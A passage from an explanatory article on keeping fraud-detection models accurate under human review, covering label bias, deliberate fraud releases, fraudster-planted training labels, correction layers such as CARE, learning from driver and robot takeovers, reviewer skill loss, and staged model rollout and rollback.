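At the illustrative costs used earlier ($200 for a missed fraud and $40 for a false decline), releasing the 500 payments in the first example would lose $60,000 on the 300 frauds and save $8,000 on the 200 honest orders, for a net cost of $52,000. If the merchant instead released 500 payments close to its threshold, where perhaps 20% are fraudulent, the net cost would be $4,000. Manapat suggests giving the team a fixed budget for deliberate fraud losses, such as $10,000 a month, and spending most of it near the threshold.

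Alternatively, analysts can check cases at random. This lets no extra fraud through, but it takes staff time and produces their opinions rather than actual outcomes. Deng simulated random audits on three financial datasets, assuming that each audit eventually revealed the true label. With too few audits, the system took longer to gather enough evidence to automate decisions, but too many became a burden. Deng's method also gives older audits less weight, adding a safety margin based on the average age of the evidence. If a bank assumes that risk could rise by 0.01 percentage points a day, audits that average 30 days old require a margin of 0.3 percentage points.

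Random release also raises an ethical problem, because the company knowingly lets some crimes succeed. With card fraud, the merchant usually bears the loss, and the cardholder has to notice and dispute the charge. Releasing these payments seems defensible if the amounts are small and the merchant has agreed to take part, especially since the results can keep many honest customers from being refused. A payment processor that sets the release rate without telling its merchants would be experimenting with their money. Releasing suspicious bank transfers is harder to justify, since a scam victim might lose their savings and never get them back. A bank can learn more safely by holding a random sample of suspicious transfers and having specialists phone the customers.

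A court can't release a random sample of defendants whom judges consider dangerous to see who commits another crime. The harm would fall on victims who never agreed to the experiment, and a refund couldn't make up for it. Researchers have to rely on differences between judges, as Angelova and colleagues did, but they can learn almost nothing this way about defendants whom every judge would detain.

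In medicine, both intervening and not intervening can cause harm. A hospital can't withhold treatment from randomly chosen patients to see whether they needed it, and a biopsy on a woman with a clear mammogram exposes her to pain and risk for little expected benefit. Controlled trials can randomise patients when doctors don't know which option is better, and patients normally have to consent. A merchant gets its most useful evidence from approving payments it believes are bad, but a doctor can't ethically give a patient the treatment that looks worse. Hospitals therefore rely more on follow-up, such as counting interval cancers after screening.

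### Disagreement and reasons

Leitão and colleagues suggest using expert consensus to supply missing labels, which can fill some of the gaps where experiments are impossible. Suppose two analysts with the error rates from the example above independently review the same 1,000 payments.

| Verdicts | Payments | Share fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Both decline | 49 | 75% |
| They disagree | 254 | 29% |
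| Both approve | 697 | 6% |

Only about a quarter of the payments that two analysts both decline are legitimate, compared with 58% when one analyst decides alone. Engineers could treat these shared declines as fairly strong evidence of fraud and send a sample of the payments the analysts disagree on to a senior analyst. The improvement will be smaller in practice because analysts make some of the same mistakes. Reviewing every payment twice would also halve the number a team can cover, so double review makes sense only for a sample.

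In some fields, even agreement may be weak evidence that a label is correct. *Social Fraud Detection Review* (2021) reports that people can be no better than chance at identifying fake online reviews. Some researchers instead use labels from a platform's own detection software, but a model trained on these mainly learns to imitate that software, including its mistakes.

The reason an analyst gives for an override can also show how far to trust the override. "The cardholder said by phone that they never placed this order" is close to confirmation of fraud, while "unusual delivery address" is only a suspicion. If randomly released payments show that 90% of refusals with the first reason are fraudulent but only 30% of those with the second, engineers can weight the labels accordingly. They shouldn't use the reason as an input to the model, because the analyst writes it after the model has scored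 the payment. But if analysts keep mentioning the same fact, such as a link between two accounts, engineers can add that fact to the model's inputs.

### Bias copied from reviewers

Training on human decisions can turn a few people's prejudices into company policy. Suppose orders from two districts have the same fraud rate, 15%, and analysts catch 49.3% of the frauds in both, but wrongly decline 12% of honest orders from the first district and 24% from the second. If every declined order is labeled as fraud, the fraud rate appears to be 17.6% in the first district and 27.8% in the second. A model trained on these labels will treat the second district as more than 50% riskier, although the true rates are equal.

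The higher scores then send more of the second district's orders to review or automatic refusal, and honest customers whose orders never go through can't prove the scores wrong. Deleting the district from the model's inputs may not help much, because other details, such as the delivery address or the shop's language setting, can reveal it. Agreement among expert analysts won't help either if they share the same prejudice. Randomly releasing some refused orders from both districts would expose the error, because many more of those from the second district than from the first would turn out to be honest.

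Reviewers can also have reasons to record fraud as honest. *The Challenge of Non-Technical Loss Detection using Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey on detecting electricity theft, mentions inspectors who may have taken bribes or received threats. A model trained on their reports would learn to classify thieves who bribe or threaten inspectors as honest customers. The online merchant faces a similar risk if a dishonest analyst approves an accomplice's orders, though chargebacks would eventually expose many of those orders.

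### Labels that fraudsters plant

Fraudsters can also influence the training data without contacting a reviewer. Tittelfitz describes how they create accounts with different combinations of details to find out which ones get past the model, then abandon the rest. An abandoned account is never used for fraud, so it may enter the training data as legitimate even though it looks like the accounts that fraudsters go on to use. Some fraudsters may create and abandon accounts to train the next model to treat similar accounts as safe.

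A merchant can make this harder by treating an account as unlabelled until it has enough genuine activity to judge. It can also limit how much any one device, address or group of linked accounts contributes to the training data, so that 1,000 accounts created on the same computer don't count as 1,000 separate examples. Neither defence will stop a fraudster who makes small, honest purchases for months, but doing so takes time and money.

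Sellers can use the same trick against fraudsters. Criminals who buy stolen card numbers often make small purchases to see which still work. When one such group targeted McKenzie's software business, the buyers' email addresses followed a pattern. McKenzie began giving those buyers the software for free, with the same message that a paying customer would see. The group recorded its dead cards as working, and soon stopped using the shop to test cards.

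## Updating the model while keeping its errors in check

Suppose settled chargebacks show that a merchant's fraud model gives orders sent to parcel lockers scores that are too low. The merchant could lower the threshold for refusing orders, which takes minutes but also turns away honest customers with home deliveries. It could retrain the model, which may fix the locker scores but can change the score of every other order too. It could keep the model and add a correction layer, a small second model that raises the score only for orders like the ones the first model underscored. Or it could change the deferral rule so that analysts see more locker orders, which takes up their time but works before the merchant has enough labels to train anything.

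### Separate models for old and new labels

Card companies get a few labels quickly from investigators and many more slowly from cardholders. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, train a separate model on each kind. One learns from older payments that cardholders have either disputed or had time to dispute. The other learns only from recent payments that investigators have checked, usually by calling the cardholder. A weighted average combines the two:

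P(fraud) = w × P(old) + (1 − w) × P(recent)

With w at 0.5, a payment that the older model scores at 0.90 and the recent one at 0.98 gets a combined score of 0.94.

The investigators' labels would have little effect if they were pooled with all the others in a single training set. The researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day, while one of their two datasets has more than 54 million payments over ten months, or about 180,000 a day. The two sets of labels also suit different tasks. Investigators see only suspicious payments, so a model trained on their answers learns to tell fraud from legitimate payments that look like fraud. In the tests, this model chose which 100 cards to check better than a model trained on all the labels together, but it was by far the worst at ranking all payments.

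The combination also chose cards better than the single model trained on everything. Averaging helps partly because investigators only see payments with scores near the top, and a payment can't average that high unless both models give it a high score. For example, an average of 0.95 requires at least 0.90 from each.

More elaborate ways of combining the models helped little or not at all. Adjusting w each day according to how well each model had done the day before was no better than fixing it at 0.5. Even choosing the best weight for each day with hindsight barely helped. The standard correction for unrepresentative training data, which gives less weight to over-represented cases, made the recent model worse. The riskiest payments are the most over-represented, so the correction gave the least weight to the cases the model most needs to learn from.

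To test the design against sudden drift, the researchers joined pairs of non-consecutive months. After the break, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7% with the combination and by 12.5% with the older model alone.

These results depend on investigators phoning the cardholder. A merchant whose analysts only read the file gets much less reliable labels, so it should give the recent model less weight or train it only on cases confirmed with the customer.

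### CARE: learning the gap between person and model

Zhang and colleagues, whose *Careful Judge* splits an AI's expected error into four parts, built a system called CARE around that split. It adds a correction layer to an existing AI and works as follows:

1. **Correct the score.** CARE estimates the gap between the AI's answers and people's answers from past reviews. The estimate combines a general bias with local corrections that carry over to similar cases. If the AI gives an order a 10% risk and reviews of similar orders suggest that the odds of fraud are three times as high, the corrected risk is 25%.
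2. **Decide whether to act alone.** CARE compares its confidence in the corrected answer with a threshold and hands the case to a person if the confidence is too low.
3. **Pick informative cases.** It can also send a person a case that it could have decided alone, if the answer is likely to reduce the need for reviews later.
4. **Learn from the answer.** The person's answer becomes the final decision and a new example for the correction layer.
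5. **Recalibrate.** CARE trains several copies of the correction layer, each without some of the reviewed cases, and tests each copy on a case it has not seen. A correct answer counts as zero and a wrong one as the copy's confidence in it. With a 5% error limit, CARE must be more confident than about 97.5% of these values to act alone, and more confident still if the copies disagree.

The last step is a form of conformal prediction. Reviewed cases are not a random sample, so CARE gives more weight to those that were unlikely to be reviewed. The threshold also has to change with the correction layer, because a threshold's guarantee holds only for the version of the layer it was fitted to.

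In tests on four datasets, CARE needed 25–81% fewer human answers than the methods it was compared with. The table shows results for an error limit of 5%. The "fixed threshold" method uses the AI's original confidence, and the "frozen" version of CARE stops learning after an initial set of labelled cases. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Decision (dataset) | Sent to a person: fixed threshold | Sent to a person: CARE, frozen | Sent to a person: CARE | Errors among all CARE decisions | Errors among CARE's automatic decisions |
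|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will this driving plan lead to a near-collision? (nuPlan) | 50.3% | 45.8% | 26.6% | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| Is this text hate speech? (HateBench) | 54.0% | 28.3% | 21.5% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| Does this video show a workplace hazard? (iSafetyBench) | 57.1% | 26.7% | 21.7% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Should the robot carry out this instruction? (ASIMOV) | 90.5% | 60.3% | 50.8% | 4.8% | 9.7% |

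The first two methods needed people to label 10% or 20% of the cases in advance, and those cases count towards their totals. If people had labelled 10% of the driving data in advance instead of 20%, the frozen version would have needed them for 38.8% of cases, still well above CARE's 26.6%.

The 5% limit applies to all decisions together, and CARE counts every human answer as correct. On the robot data, half of the decisions were assigned to humans, so nearly one in ten of the automatic decisions could be wrong without breaking the limit. No live reviewers took part; the "human" answers were the datasets' own labels or, for driving, came from a more realistic simulation. The experiments also left out the third step, so they don't show whether picking informative cases helps.

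CARE's guarantee assumes that cases keep coming from the same source and that the reviewer is always right. Neither assumption holds in fraud detection. Fraudsters change their methods, often in response to the model, and the three analysts at the online merchant were right about 82% of the time when they saw the score. If reviewers that accurate had decided the 26.6% of driving cases that CARE passed to them, the overall error rate would have been about 9% instead of 4.4%. The correction layer would also have been trained on their wrong answers.

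Because fraud is rare, a bank would also need separate limits for missed frauds and false declines, as with other forms of conformal prediction. Picking informative cases may also be unrealistic. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect investigators to ignore requests to check payments that are probably honest, since each check takes time away from riskier payments. A fraud team could still use CARE's correction layer and recalibrate after each update. Training the layer on chargebacks and confirmed calls would be safer than training it on every analyst verdict, but the layer would learn more slowly.

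### Learning from a takeover

An analyst who overrides a refusal can only approve instead. A driver who takes over from an automated car provides more information, because the takeover suggests that the car was making a mistake and also shows what it should have done. But drivers often react late and sometimes take over when nothing is wrong.

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, used 11,162 recordings of takeovers in Chinese production cars, covering the 30 seconds before and after each one. A driving model trained simply to copy what happened also learns the driver's delay. The researchers therefore created alternatives for the moments before the takeover. Some applied the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, and others varied the car's own plans. A scoring model trained on normal driving and the takeovers then ranked the alternatives.

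The researchers replaced the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only when an alternative scored clearly higher, which happened about a third of the time. In 587 traffic scenes reconstructed from other takeovers, the original model succeeded 70.9% of the time. Copying the drivers raised this to 75.3%, and the new method raised it to 81.6%. Replacing the path whenever any alternative scored higher worked slightly less well. The other vehicles in these simulations followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the test didn't measure how real drivers would respond to the car.

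Fraud investigators already do something similar. When they find a fraudulent payment, they typically check all recent payments on the card, so the model can learn from the first fraudulent payment as well as the one that triggered the alert.

Earlier corrections aren't always better. In *TimelyDAgger* (2026), a simulated robot learning to open a drawer succeeded 42% of the time after training on immediate takeovers and 78% after training on later ones, with the same amount of expert data. Immediate takeovers probably show the robot a lot that it could already do. People's corrections also aren't always improvements. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot, and their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. Still, corrections made where the robot fails can be very useful. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), two rounds of them raised average success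 on seven tasks by 49.1 percentage points, more than additional complete demonstrations did.

Robots can also use a correction layer, but it has to switch on at the right time. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) compared two ways of training the switch. A switch trained on situations in which a person was already correcting the robot never turned the layer on in ten runs without a person. In those training situations, the person had usually moved the robot somewhere it would not have gone alone. A switch trained on the moments just before people stepped in turned the layer on in all ten runs. A correction layer for fraud should likewise use only what the merchant knew when the model scored the order.

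Engineers must also choose how often to update the layer. The system in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) updates it after every takeover, while most earlier methods wait for a batch. Immediate updates suit a robot whose operator can see the result and correct it again. In fraud, a wrong correction could affect thousands of payments before the first chargeback arrives, so batches are safer.

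### Better models get fewer corrections

As a model improves, it hands fewer cases to people and gets fewer new labels. In CARE's driving test, people decided 43.8% of the first 1,000 cases and 25.6% of the last 1,000. In *ALOE* (2026), which trained a robot to assemble phones, the human share of the recorded data fell from 81.2% to 6.0%. This saves people work, but if the cases then change, the model has fewer recent examples to learn from.

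The deferral rule can run short of evidence in the same way. The system Mou and colleagues built to track a reviewer's recent performance receives feedback on whether the reviewer was right only for the cases it defers. For the others, it carries forward the last observed result. If the system defers less after a tired analyst makes a few mistakes, it also gets less evidence of whether the analyst has recovered. The random cases suggested earlier for comparing analysts would also prevent this.

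Reviewers also lose practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that pays to keep its staff skilled at finding errors alongside an automated checker. Human skill is less valuable while the checker works, so an organisation with a better checker invests less in training. In an illustrative numerical example, a better checker raises the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3%. But if it fails, the staff catch only 21.5%, compared with 75.0% for staff who had the weaker checker. This gap shrinks to six percentage points after ten periods of retraining.

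The best real-world evidence they cite is an observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Doctors working without AI found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterward. Loss of skill could explain the drop, but so could changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort.

New staff may be affected most. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that people often build expertise by repeating simple tasks, and AI takes over these tasks first. An analyst who joins a fraud team today might see only the difficult cases, without having learned what ordinary orders look like.

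Some industries set a minimum amount of practice. To stay active, a licensed nuclear reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, and an airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. A bank could give each analyst a monthly quota of ordinary cases with the model's score hidden. If some of those cases have known outcomes, the bank can also use them to test whether the analyst could cope without the model.

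Retraining people after the model fails is not enough, because training takes time. In an example from Gan and Gan, staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, so the organisation has to start with 37% more skill than it needs (1 / 0.9³ = 1.37).

### Testing a new version before it decides anything

A merchant should test an updated model before using it, on cases that were not used to train the model or choose its settings. The most recent settled cases make the best test, because the model will be used on payments later than those it learned from. A random selection from the whole period can make the model look better than it is, especially if payments from the same stolen card appear in both training and testing. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues removed the card number from their model's inputs because a model given the number could learn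 to recognise cards with earlier frauds, which a real company would already have blocked.

The merchant should also look at results for each type of case, because an overall gain can hide a loss. When Ren and colleagues trained their model to copy drivers, its overall success rate rose by 4.4 percentage points, but it did worse when another vehicle cut in and when it had to pass an obstacle with traffic coming the other way. The published rates imply losses of about five scenes in the first situation and one in the second, so they could be due to chance. A fraud team that sees a similar drop, for example among customers in one country, should collect more cases from that group before releasing the model.

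Next, the new model can run beside the old one, scoring every live payment while only the old model's decisions take effect. This quickly reveals practical faults, such as a missing data feed that fills an input with zeros. It also shows how much review work the new model would create. If it sent 20% of orders to review instead of 15%, a team that is now busy 80% of the time would have more work than it could finish, and the queue would keep growing.

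Running the new model silently reveals outcomes only for payments the old model approves. Suppose the two models disagree on 1,000 payments. The old model approves 600 that the new one would refuse, and chargebacks will eventually show which model was right. The old model refuses the other 400, which the new one would approve. If the merchant randomly releases 5% of refused payments, it will learn the outcomes of only about 20 of those 400. A new model that is better mainly because it refuses fewer honest customers therefore needs a longer trial or a higher release rate to demonstrate the improvement.

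### Releasing it in stages and taking it back

A silent model can't show how analysts will use its scores or how fraudsters will adapt, so the merchant should then let the model decide a small share of payments. As with random releases, the merchant should assign each customer or card to one model instead of making a new random choice for each attempt.

The first stage can reveal only large problems. Suppose the old model misses three frauds in every 10,000 payments and the new one misses six. If the new model handles 1% of a million payments, it will miss about six frauds, but the old model would also miss six or more about 8% of the time by chance. With 10% of the payments, the new model will miss about 60 frauds and the old one would miss about 30, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. Chargebacks arrive slowly, but a sudden rise in refusals is visible within hours, so the merchant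 can set a limit on refusals in advance that automatically triggers a switch back to the old model.

The old and new models should run during the same period. In the tests by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, every model's alerts were most accurate in the month with the most fraudulent cards and did poorly in the month with the fewest. A new model released just before a wave of fraud could look better than the old one only because fraud had increased.

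To switch back, the merchant needs the old model along with its thresholds, correction layer and deferral rule, because a score of 0.6 may mean something different in each version. The merchant also has to undo the faulty model's blocks and stored refusals, as it would when reversing a single override. The old model will have become less accurate if the merchant hasn't updated it for months.

It is harder to undo the influence of one bad reviewer, such as an analyst who approved an accomplice's orders. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, studied this problem with simulated robots that several people corrected in turn. Deleting one person's corrections and retraining on all the rest at once gave the wrong result, mainly because it lost the order in which the robot had learned. They got the right result by restoring the version saved before that person's first correction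 and repeating every later update in order, without that person's corrections. This requires recording who made each correction and when, the model's own answer and the training settings, and saving a copy of the model before each update.

Replaying the log worked only when people took over completely. When they nudged the robot's action instead, no method the researchers tested fully removed the influence of the person whose data was being deleted. If a nudge moves the action 30% of the way towards what the user wants, the recorded correction is still 70% the robot's action, including behavior it learned from that person. An analyst who sees a score of 20% and changes it to 30% is probably making the same kind of correction. Recording analysts' own judgments before they see the score would make their labels easier to separate later.

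Revoking a bad reviewer's access is also not enough, because their old corrections remain in the training data. In one test, the robot kept training with the remaining users, who all opposed the removed person's habit. The habit shrank to 15% of its original strength and stayed there until the old corrections were deleted, which reduced it to 2%. The log was of limited use for identifying the responsible user. When one of three users was clearly harmful, the log could be used to identify that person in 85–95% of runs, but when six users simply had different preferences, it ranked their influence no better than a count of each person's corrections.
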